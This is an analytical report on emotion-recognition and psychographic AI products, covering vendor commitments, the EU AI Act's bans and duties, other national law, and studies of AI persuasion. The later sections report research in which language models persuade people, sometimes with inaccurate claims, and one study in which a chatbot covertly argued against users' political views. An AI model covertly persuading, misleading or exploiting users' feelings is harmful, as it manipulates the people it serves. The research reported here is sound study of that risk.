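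In a reply added to *Emotion analytics used in AI recruitment tools*, an article on the technology news site The Sociable, a HireVue spokesperson said the company's assessments had "never 'read emotions'" or tried to guess candidates' inner states, and looked only at job-relevant skills. The spokesperson also said HireVue agreed with Lisa Feldman Barrett's observations about faces.

The reply could be literally true. A developer can train a model on past candidates' facial movements and later job performance without using emotion labels such as "anger". The model might still mark down a candidate who frowns while thinking. A contract that banned only "emotion inference" might not have applied to HireVue's product.

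When HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, it said the visual data added little. That is a good reason, but it doesn't explain why HireVue acted then, after selling the feature for years. The timing suggests that publicity mattered, since the complaint, AI Now's call for a ban and a wave of critical articles all came in the preceding 14 months or so.

The law seems to have played a smaller part. An Illinois law on AI analysis of job interviews took effect in January 2020, but it regulated the practice without banning it. Three months after EPIC's complaint, the commission had not said whether it would investigate. The feature was probably also easy to give up, because it contributed little to the assessment and HireVue could keep selling the rest. Criticism may have less effect on a vendor that sells only emotion scores.

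### Affectiva

MIT Technology Review reported that Affectiva sold its technology to HireVue, although the company declined to comment on specific customers. The article doesn't explain what HireVue did with the technology. Affectiva's founders had often spoken about privacy and ethics, so the sale looks like a broken promise.

Affectiva may have kept to its stated limits, however. The refusal Rana el Kaliouby described in 2022 covered security and surveillance but not hiring, even though a rejected candidate can lose as much as someone stopped by a guard. A company that chooses its own exclusions can avoid excluding the markets it needs.

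Rosalind Picard, who co-founded Affectiva, told MIT Technology Review that she had left in 2013 and did not support HireVue's claims. Her disapproval could not bind Affectiva. Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021, so any refusal that Affectiva never put in writing now depends on the new owner. If Hume AI were sold, its terms would let it transfer its contracts, including its rights over customers' data, without notice or consent.

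Affectiva's later focus on cars is easier to explain by money and technical difficulty than by criticism. According to el Kaliouby, each application needs its own engineering, so a small company has to choose a market, and regulators were pushing carmakers towards driver monitoring. Nothing in her account would have ruled out recruitment if the same engineering had been more profitable there.

### Microsoft

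Microsoft went further than either company when it withdrew emotion inference from its general face-analysis service in June 2022, giving existing customers a year to stop using the feature. Once a feature is gone, customers can't misuse it, so the company doesn't have to monitor them or terminate contracts.

Microsoft cited scientific evidence, and it had better evidence than most vendors. It could draw on Rhue's 2018 study of Microsoft's own service, the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, and a 2021 warning from Hernandez and colleagues that these tools were reaching people who did not know the tools' limits.

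The evidence was available well before Microsoft acted, so something else must have influenced the timing. Microsoft was reviewing its rules for responsible AI at the time, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, although no part of it was yet in force. Dropping emotion scores probably cost Microsoft little, since they were one small feature of a very large cloud business. Hume AI would give up a much larger share of its business by doing the same.

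Microsoft's withdrawal applied only to its own service. Former customers could move to another vendor, and some general-purpose AI models now label the emotion in a photograph if a user asks.

### What an enforceable commitment would contain

To bind anyone, a commitment has to describe an act that a third party could recognise. "We support human well-being" does not. A clause on recruitment could do so by forbidding customers to use any score derived from a candidate's face or voice when deciding whom to interview, hire or reject. It would cover models like HireVue's as well as those with emotion labels, whether the vendor called the output an expression, an emotion or a soft skill.

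The clause should be in the main contract and override other documents. If it refers to guidelines, it should name a dated version so that nobody can weaken them by editing a web page. It should also survive the sale of the company and apply to customers who negotiate their own orders.

Contracts should bind the vendor too, but most of these restrict customers and leave the vendor free to ignore violations. A stronger contract would require the vendor to ask what an application is for before granting access, check again when the use changes, and close accounts that break the rules. The vendor could report each year how many applications it refused and how many accounts it closed. Such figures would make Cowen's claim that Hume AI allows only supported uses far more convincing.

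Independent researchers should be free to publish test results even if the vendor objects. The vendor could reasonably ask them to name the version they tested and share their method.

Job candidates and callers have the most reason to complain, but they usually can't enforce anything. The contract could name them as entitled to its protection and give them notice before any analysis, a way to refuse without losing the job or the service, and access to their own scores. Without notice, candidates may not know they have anything to complain about.

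Regulators can sometimes enforce promises that appear in no contract. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Cambridge Analytica rested on a false assurance to Facebook users, and a vendor that advertises safeguards it doesn't apply could face the same charge of deception. But a regulator must have the time and will to bring the case.

For this reason, several researchers told MIT Technology Review that they wanted rules that don't depend on vendors' goodwill. Picard wanted rules modeled on the US law on lie detectors, which bars most private employers from using them or asking about the results. She would also make emotion recognition opt-in and require companies to disclose how they tested it. Nuria Oliver, a data scientist, contrasted the lack of certification for such products with the checks on food and medicines. Meredith Whittaker, then co-director of AI Now, wanted to ban uses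 such as job screening and relax the ban only if research showed that the products worked.

A vendor whose rules are stricter than the law requires can expect to lose some sales. MorphCast's ban on using its product for employment decisions costs it little where the law already forbids that use, but elsewhere an employer who wants to score candidates can buy from a competitor.

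## What the EU AI Act prohibits and what it permits

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already forbids employers to score candidates' emotions. Most regulators had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, but the EU chose binding rules. The Act bans a short list of practices, puts detailed duties on a longer list of "high-risk" systems, requires that people be told what some systems are, and leaves the rest alone. How it treats an emotion-recognition product depends mainly on whose emotions the product reads and where, and very little on how well the product works.

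The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out the European Commission's reading of the bans in February 2025. The guidelines are meant to help national authorities and companies apply the law, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

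The ban applies to both sellers and users. If a Paris employer scores candidates' voices for emotion with software sold for that purpose, the employer breaks the law as the deployer and the vendor breaks it as the provider. A vendor in New York that sells in the EU has the same duty as one in Munich.

General emotion-recognition services are harder to classify, because the same software can score cinema audiences or staff. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the law is also unclear about products that recognise emotions only as a secondary feature, such as a tool that transcribes meetings. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that the ban may cover sellers whose technology is merely capable of inferring emotions. Read literally, this would outlaw every emotion-recognition service, but the guidelines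 also accept that companies may use such systems on customers.

Whether the Act prohibits a product probably depends on the use the vendor offers it for. If so, Hume AI would take a legal risk by offering EU customers the job-interview use on its sales page, while MorphCast's contractual ban on employment decisions would give it some protection.

### What counts as inferring an emotion

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. According to the European Commission, software *identifies* an emotion when it compares a face or voice directly with an emotion programmed into it, and *infers* one when it works the emotion out, for example with a model that has learned from data. The prohibition in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only inferring, but the Commission reads it as covering both, so on that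 reading a vendor cannot avoid it by using fixed formulas instead of machine learning.

Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, gives eleven examples of emotions, including anger, shame and amusement. The European Commission wants authorities to read the list broadly, and says a vendor cannot escape the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

This weakens the industry's main defence, that its products measure only how people appear to others. A score for how frustrated an employee sounds is very close to the Commission's example. Hume AI could still argue that a prediction of listeners' opinions is not an inference about the speaker, and a court might agree. But an employer who buys frustration scores for named employees will find it hard to argue that the scores are not about those employees.

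Merely detecting an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, does not meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The European Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. If the software inferred that a newsreader was happy, it would be recognising an emotion. The definition therefore covers the emotion scores that AFFDEX calculates from facial movements, but not its score for raised lip corners.

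Hernandez and colleagues recommended a similar distinction to make products more honest, but the legal version does less to protect workers. A supermarket could rank its cashiers by smiles per hour without inferring any emotion, and the cashiers would feel the same pressure to perform. That ranking system would probably be high-risk under the Act, because the high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

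Physical states such as pain and fatigue are also outside the definition, and Recital 18 mentions systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The boundary is hard to draw in practice, since someone with a drooping face may be exhausted, bored or sad. The ban does not cover a lorry camera that reports closed eyes, but the owner of one that reports boredom would need the safety exception because it infers a worker's emotion.

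Personality is not an emotion, so software that estimates a candidate's conscientiousness from a video, as Retorio's did, does not obviously break Article 5(1)(f). Neither does a model that predicts job performance directly from facial movements. Both would count as high-risk recruitment systems. A candidate could reasonably find this distinction strange, because judging character from a face has no better scientific support than judging mood from one.

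### The biometric-data requirement

The Act defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission counts faces, voices, gait, heartbeats, brain activity and typing rhythm, but not written text. The ban therefore covers an employer that infers an employee's anger from their typing rhythm, but not one that infers their mood from the text of their emails.

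The exclusion of text leaves a large gap. A call centre could transcribe its agents' calls, delete the audio and run a language model over the text to look for resentment. Article 5(1)(f) would probably not apply, even though the analysis would be as intrusive as a voice score and, El-Tawil and colleagues' results suggest, possibly more accurate. Data-protection law and the rules on high-risk employment systems could still apply.

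The definition of biometric data is also disputed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, biometric data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission relies on the difference. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that Recital 14 of the Act says the definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the court read the definition as narrowly as the GDPR's, software that reads a face without being able to identify anyone could fall outside the ban. That would defeat much of the ban's purpose, since employers already know whom they are interviewing and don't need the software to identify them.

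### Workplaces, schools and the exception

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, home offices and video calls. In its interpretation, the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects job candidates, whom the article does not mention. Software that tracks the emotional tone of a hybrid team's video calls is prohibited even if the aim is to prevent conflict. A manager in the EU who used MorphCast's Zoom plug-in to see which staff look bored would therefore probably break the law, even if MorphCast's contract allows it.

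The ban on emotion recognition also covers schools, universities and vocational colleges, including their admissions tests. A language-learning app may respond to a private customer's emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use the same app. Exam software may track a student's gaze to catch cheating, as long as it does not also detect anxiety.

Although the article does not mention it, the Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the results are never shared with human resources and cannot affect the agent's assessment or promotion. Sales coaching of the kind that Hume AI advertises could qualify, but only if whoever decides bonuses does not see the scores, and in small teams the coach often decides bonuses.

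The medical and safety exception is narrow. According to the European Commission, therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Employers cannot use the exception to detect burnout or depression or to monitor general stress. They may measure stress or lack of concentration in someone working with dangerous machines or chemicals if either poses a specific danger, but may not reuse the data to judge the person's work. They must also consider whether something less intrusive would work. The exception allows tools that help autistic, blind or deaf people at work or in education.

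### Manipulative and exploitative systems

Article 5 also contains two bans that apply in every setting, including advertising and political campaigns. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The ban applies only if this causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm.

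Psychographic tailoring could count as a manipulative technique. The European Commission gives the example of "personalised manipulation", in which highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data influence them to the point of significant harm. The company need not have intended any harm. An algorithm can also learn manipulative techniques by itself, so the owner of a shopping app that learned to keep its customers lonely could not avoid responsibility by saying that nobody had programmed it to. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider avoids the prohibition only if it has taken suitable precautions against likely harm.

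The required effect on behaviour is much harder to show. Minor influence and lawful persuasion are not enough, and the experiments on personality-matched adverts found mostly minor influence. An introvert who books a quiet cottage because the advert was matched to their personality has probably made an informed decision.

An authority doesn't have to prove that behaviour changed if the system's aim was to distort it. A vendor that boasts of exploiting voters' psychological weaknesses, as Cambridge Analytica's chief executive did, would be giving the authority evidence of that aim. The authority would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

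According to the European Commission, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The effect on each individual must still be material. If a million people each bought an unnecessary lipstick, the harm would therefore probably not be significant, however much the retailer earned.

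Authorities normally consider the average person in the group that the system targets, as in EU consumer law. For very personalised messages, they may consider a specific individual instead. The distinction matters for a casino that uses personality profiles to find people prone to compulsive gambling, since a tiny average effect could hide severe harm to a few of them. Article 5(1)(a) could plausibly apply to the casino.

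The same casino might escape Article 5(1)(b), because impulsiveness and neuroticism are not on its list of vulnerabilities. The ban better fits a lender that identifies people in debt and times its offers for the day their rent is due, since the lender exploits their economic situation and the likely harm is financial. Using a profile of someone's finances is therefore more likely to breach Article 5(1)(b) than using a profile of their personality.

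### High-risk duties and the duty to inform

The Act classes any emotion recognition it does not ban as high-risk. The provider will have to manage the risks, use suitable training data, check for bias, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. Outside assessors can also be involved, something the Act otherwise requires only for a few kinds of product.

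These duties would improve on current practice, in which Hume AI can claim the "highest overall AUC" without giving the figure. But the duty to declare accuracy does not require a vendor to show that its scores match what people feel. The vendor could probably comply by reporting how well its scores agree with raters' judgments.

The timetable changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the current dates.

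| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5, including emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated sexual images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition, recruitment and other listed uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
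| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when an emotion-recognition system is operating on them. A call centre that scores its callers' frustration should already be doing this. The article does not require deployers to obtain consent, so it falls short of what Hume's committee and the Microsoft researchers asked for. A caller who needs to reach their bank may have no choice but to stay on the line after hearing the notice.

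Existing products get a generous exemption from the high-risk duties, but not from the bans. If a vendor has lawfully sold a system in the EU before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A single sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may matter less for voice models, which companies replace often, than for a camera system that stays in a shop for ten years.

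The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. To find out whether a system scores Black customers as angrier than white ones, a company needs to know who is Black, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on race. A new Article 4a allows companies to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with conditions on security, access and deletion. Deployers, as well as providers, can now rely on this rule, so a call centre could run the comparison that Rhue ran on basketball players.

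Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3 per cent for a breach of the transparency rules, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The maximum is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore pay at most €700,000 for selling software to score job candidates. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, but not for banned practices.

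### Six cases

The table applies these rules to six common uses. It covers only the AI Act and the political advertising rules, but the GDPR also applies to all six if the data are personal.

| Use | Banned? | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a job candidate's emotions from face or voice | Yes | None needed, since the use is illegal |
| Scoring call-centre agents' emotions from their voices | Yes, except for personal training that cannot affect their jobs | Permitted training use is high-risk, and agents must be told |
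| Scoring call-centre customers' emotions from their voices | No | High-risk, and callers must be told |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | No, because fatigue is not an emotion | Vehicle-safety law |
| Choosing adverts in a shop from customers' facial expressions | No, unless it manipulates people and is likely to cause significant harm | High-risk if it infers emotions, and customers must be told |
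| Matching political adverts to voters' personalities | Rarely, because of the harm threshold | Political advertising rules, and high-risk if the AI system is meant to influence votes |

The two call-centre cases are hard to separate because every call includes both the caller's voice and the employee's. The European Commission accepts that a bank or supermarket may use emotion recognition to look for suspicious customers if it makes sure that it does not track employees. By the same reasoning, a call centre should analyse only the caller's side of the recording.

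A call-centre manager could use emotion-recognition AI to rank agents by how angry their callers sound. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't seem to forbid this, because the system infers the callers' emotions rather than the agents', but the ranking would be a high-risk way of evaluating workers. It would also be unfair to agents who handle complaints.

The Act's rules on driver monitoring are more complicated for systems that detect more than fatigue. Affectiva's "road rage" feature inferred an emotion, so it would be high-risk in a private car and would fall under the workplace ban in a taxi unless the company could justify it as a safety measure. To do that, the company would have to show that an alert based on speed or steering would not work as well.

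### Political advertising

The rules that matter most for personality-matched political adverts are in another law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, whose main provisions have applied since 10 October 2025. It requires political adverts to carry a label and information about who paid for them. Online, a campaign may use personal data to target adverts only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit consent for that purpose. Campaigns may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or religion.

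Cambridge Analytica's method would have failed these tests, since millions of the people in its data had never used the quiz app. But the regulation does not ban personality targeting as such. A party could ask its supporters to fill in a questionnaire, obtain their explicit consent and send them adverts matched to their openness scores. Probably few people would agree, and the experiments described earlier suggest that the party would gain little from it.

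Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025 took place more than seven months before the targeting rules applied, so neither the campaign tactics nor the result can show whether the rules work. Their largest effect so far is that Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, citing the regulation's complexity and legal uncertainty. This ended paid personality targeting in political adverts on their services, but also harmless adverts for village meetings. It may also have favoured parties whose posts already spread widely without payment.

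### Enforcement and the Budapest Bank case

No fine under Article 5(1)(f) seems to have become public by early December 2026. This does not show that employers are obeying the law, because many countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Candidates also rarely know that software has scored their emotions, so they have little reason to complain.

National authorities will supervise most emotion-recognition vendors and the companies that use their products. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that every case needs its own assessment. The EU's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both, as well as systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether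 it will. The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, which Stan describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), are separate.

The best-known European decision on emotion recognition predates the Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €700,000 at the time, for breaching several principles of the GDPR. The bank had used AI to analyse recorded customer-service calls for signs of emotion, partly to decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice analysis. The authority said that employees' interests needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position.

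Companies that score customers can break privacy law even when Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act permits the use. The Hungarian authority penalised Budapest Bank over its customers as well as its staff. It treated the voice analysis as ordinary personal data, so it did not need to decide whether the data were biometric. A vendor could therefore show that its data are not biometric under the AI Act and still lose a case like this one.

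### Is the ban too narrow?

Critics object that the Act allows most emotion recognition to continue. In a joint opinion on the draft law, the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for a much wider ban, with exceptions for uses such as health and research. Recital 44 cites doubts about the science as a reason for the Act's ban, and those doubts apply to reading anger in a shopper's face as much as in a cashier's.

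The main reply is that the ban rests on unequal power as well as weak science. A cashier who refuses emotion recognition may lose their job, while a shopper can usually go elsewhere, and a wrong guess about a shopper may lead only to a badly chosen advert. This is a good reason to leave shops out of the ban, but a poor one for leaving out police stations, borders and benefits offices, where people have even less freedom to leave. High-risk duties will eventually apply to those uses, but they would require better documentation of software like iBorderCtrl without banning it.

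Extending the ban to every use could also prevent research and remove tools that disabled people choose for themselves, unless the law had more exceptions. A better extension would cover situations in which a person depends on the organisation doing the measuring, such as police interviews, border checks and claims for benefits. It should also cover emotions that an employer infers from staff emails, because the employer has just as much power over staff when it analyses their words instead of their faces.

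### Is the ban too vague?

Lawyers have also complained that the ban is unclear. Santalu, in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?*, examined ambiguities in the definition before the guidelines appeared, and the Future of Privacy Forum still finds several. The Act does not separate emotions from moods or explain what an "intention" is. The definition in Article 3(39) covers intentions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention them. An employer might therefore claim that software that predicts from employees' faces who is about to resign is legal because it detects an intention.

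The European Commission has answered part of this in its guidelines, where it interprets the ban as covering systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions". The Dutch data-protection authority takes the same view. But neither can bind a court, and a company facing a fine of 7 per cent of its turnover would have good reason to argue that the ban should not extend beyond its wording.

The vagueness is a smaller problem for the uses that cause most concern. The guidelines make clear that scoring a candidate's nervousness is not allowed. The doubtful cases mostly involve products with several functions, or labels chosen to fall just outside the definition, such as "energy" or "engagement". Some vagueness also helps to prevent evasion, because companies could easily get around a precise list of forbidden labels by inventing new ones. The Commission could still help honest companies by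 publishing decisions on doubtful labels.

### The United States and Britain

The United States has no general federal ban on emotion recognition. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on deceptive claims, but that ban does not forbid an accurate product. Some state laws go further. Illinois requires employers to tell candidates about AI analysis of their video interviews and get their consent. The EU forbids emotion scoring in interviews even if candidates agree.

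California's new law on workplace surveillance is closest to Article 5(1)(f), but it seems to leave out job applicants, whom the European Commission includes. Its penalties are far below the EU's maximum, although they could add up for an employer that monitors thousands of people.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but employers have to comply with data-protection and equality law, so a candidate whom the software marked down because of a disability could bring a discrimination claim. In 2022 the ICO, the regulator that had investigated Cambridge Analytica, warned organisations against relying on immature emotion-analysis technology. A British employer that scores candidates' faces may be breaking the law, but a regulator or court would have to examine how it used the data, whereas in the EU the scoring itself is illegal.

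## What these products show about manipulation by frontier models

The rules on emotion scoring and political adverts mostly deal with products built for one job, but much of the worry about manipulation now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Emotion-recognition and psychographic products could be an early warning about these models in three ways. They may show a weak form of an ability that stronger models will have in full. Their technology and staff may move into the laboratories that build frontier models. The vendors' promises, few of which were binding, may show how far the laboratories' own promises can be trusted.

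### Does a profile make a chatbot more persuasive?

Cambridge Analytica claimed that the key to persuading people was knowing their personalities. If that were right, a chatbot that had stored years of a user's private conversations would be far more persuasive than one that had no information about them. Researchers can test this by giving a model personal information about the user in some conversations and withholding it in others.

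Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

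Researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest added the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons for it, to the model's instructions. Another trained models on earlier conversations together with facts about the participants, such as age, gender and party. The last used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. A typical persuasive chat moved people by about 9 points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

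Other changes mattered much more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims the model made, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points.

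The personal information in these experiments was mostly political and demographic. It did not include Big Five scores or readings of the participant's mood, so the result does not rule out a larger gain from those. A model without a profile can still read what the person types and answer each objection. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much a profile adds to a conversation, which is the figure that matters to a company selling profiles.

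The most persuasive method, telling the model to use facts, also made the newer GPT-4o less accurate. Only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under others. False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that was not. But a person who changes their mind after hearing 25 claims, nine of them wrong, has been misled, and misleading them did not require knowing their personality.

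### A corrected result on personalised debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is the best-known evidence for personalised AI persuasion. In its experiment, 900 people debated another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

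GPT-4 with this information was the most persuasive. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human opponent, and human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had it.

The original article also reported that personalised GPT-4 beat ordinary GPT-4, the comparison that shows whether the profile helped, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The best estimate is that personal information raised the odds by 49 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per cent rise, so the experiment is too small to tell a large benefit from none.

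GPT-4's instructions also limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not persuade by presenting many facts. Personal details may help more in short exchanges, such as replies on social media, than in the long chats that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. An experiment that varied both the length of the replies and the use of a profile could test this.

### AI against expert persuaders

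Models have since been more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid skilled people to compete with AI in live text conversations about British policy. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000.

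The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political subject. It also shows how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
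| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed explains much of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

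The AI also affected how much money people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves and had given it no personality profile. In these donation chats, people also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although it could see only what they typed.

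Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments re-rated their views five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

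This is strong evidence against treating profiling products as a preview of frontier models. The products depend on knowing something hidden about a person, and they mostly fail because they guess badly or because the knowledge isn't very useful. The models in these experiments succeeded by quickly producing many relevant arguments, so Retorio's trouble with glasses and headscarves is not evidence about that ability.

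The mismatch could mislead people. Someone who learned in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica's models were unimpressive might have concluded that AI persuasion was a myth, and would have been wrong by 2025. Believing the company's boasts might instead have led people to focus only on restricting personal data, which would hardly have weakened the chatbots that won these contests.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

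People in these experiments were paid to sit through an argument. In ordinary use, a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk annoying the user. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot to find out how much this difference matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the test began. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against the views of one group on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot over the same period. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot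 openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect was barely statistically significant for opinion and indistinguishable from zero for the hypothetical vote.

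Part of the difference arose because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. Even so, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it.

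More openings might not have helped much, however. People whose earlier chats offered the most natural openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A covert mention might be a passing remark about basic income in a chat about budgeting. These mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

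Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that wants to persuade people strongly would have to do so openly, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

The researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, deliberately kept those instructions restrained, and told participants that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company that trained its model to persuade could make it more persuasive. The result also applies best to subjects that people rarely mention. Users of a companion app may talk about loneliness every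 evening, so an app designed to exploit loneliness would have many chances to do so.

### Google's deal with Hume AI

In January 2026, Google DeepMind licensed technology from Hume AI and hired its chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several of its engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Hume AI continued as a separate business.

Google's hiring of Hume's CEO, Alan Cowen, is the clearest case of people and technology moving from the emotion-recognition industry into a frontier laboratory. According to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, the purpose was to improve Google's voice AI. A better voice assistant could stop talking when someone sounds impatient, but it could also detect that a customer is wavering and make one more offer. The hire does not show which of these Google will build.

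The Initiative's rules apply to customers, if at all, through Hume AI's terms of service, which don't cover the work its staff do after moving to another employer. Similar rules would have force at Google only if Google adopted them itself.

The deal is weaker evidence that Google needed Hume AI to read emotions. In the 2025 EmoNet-Voice test, Gemini 2.5 Pro already agreed with human raters more closely than Hume AI's voice model did. General-purpose models learn a good deal about emotion from ordinary training data, as GPT-4o learned to judge character from faces. Frontier models would keep most of that ability even if every specialist vendor closed.

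### Voice systems that detect distress and ignore it

An assistant that exploits a user's feelings has to detect them and then act on them. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested these two steps separately in four commercial speech-to-speech systems: one from OpenAI, one from Google and two from Alibaba.

Each system played an agent in three phone calls where the caller's words conflicted with their voice. In one, an emergency dispatcher rings back a caller who insists, while crying, that nothing is wrong. In another, a bank customer approves a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, which could mean someone is forcing them. In the third, a person agrees to volunteer at a food drive in an obviously sarcastic tone. Each system handled each call five times.

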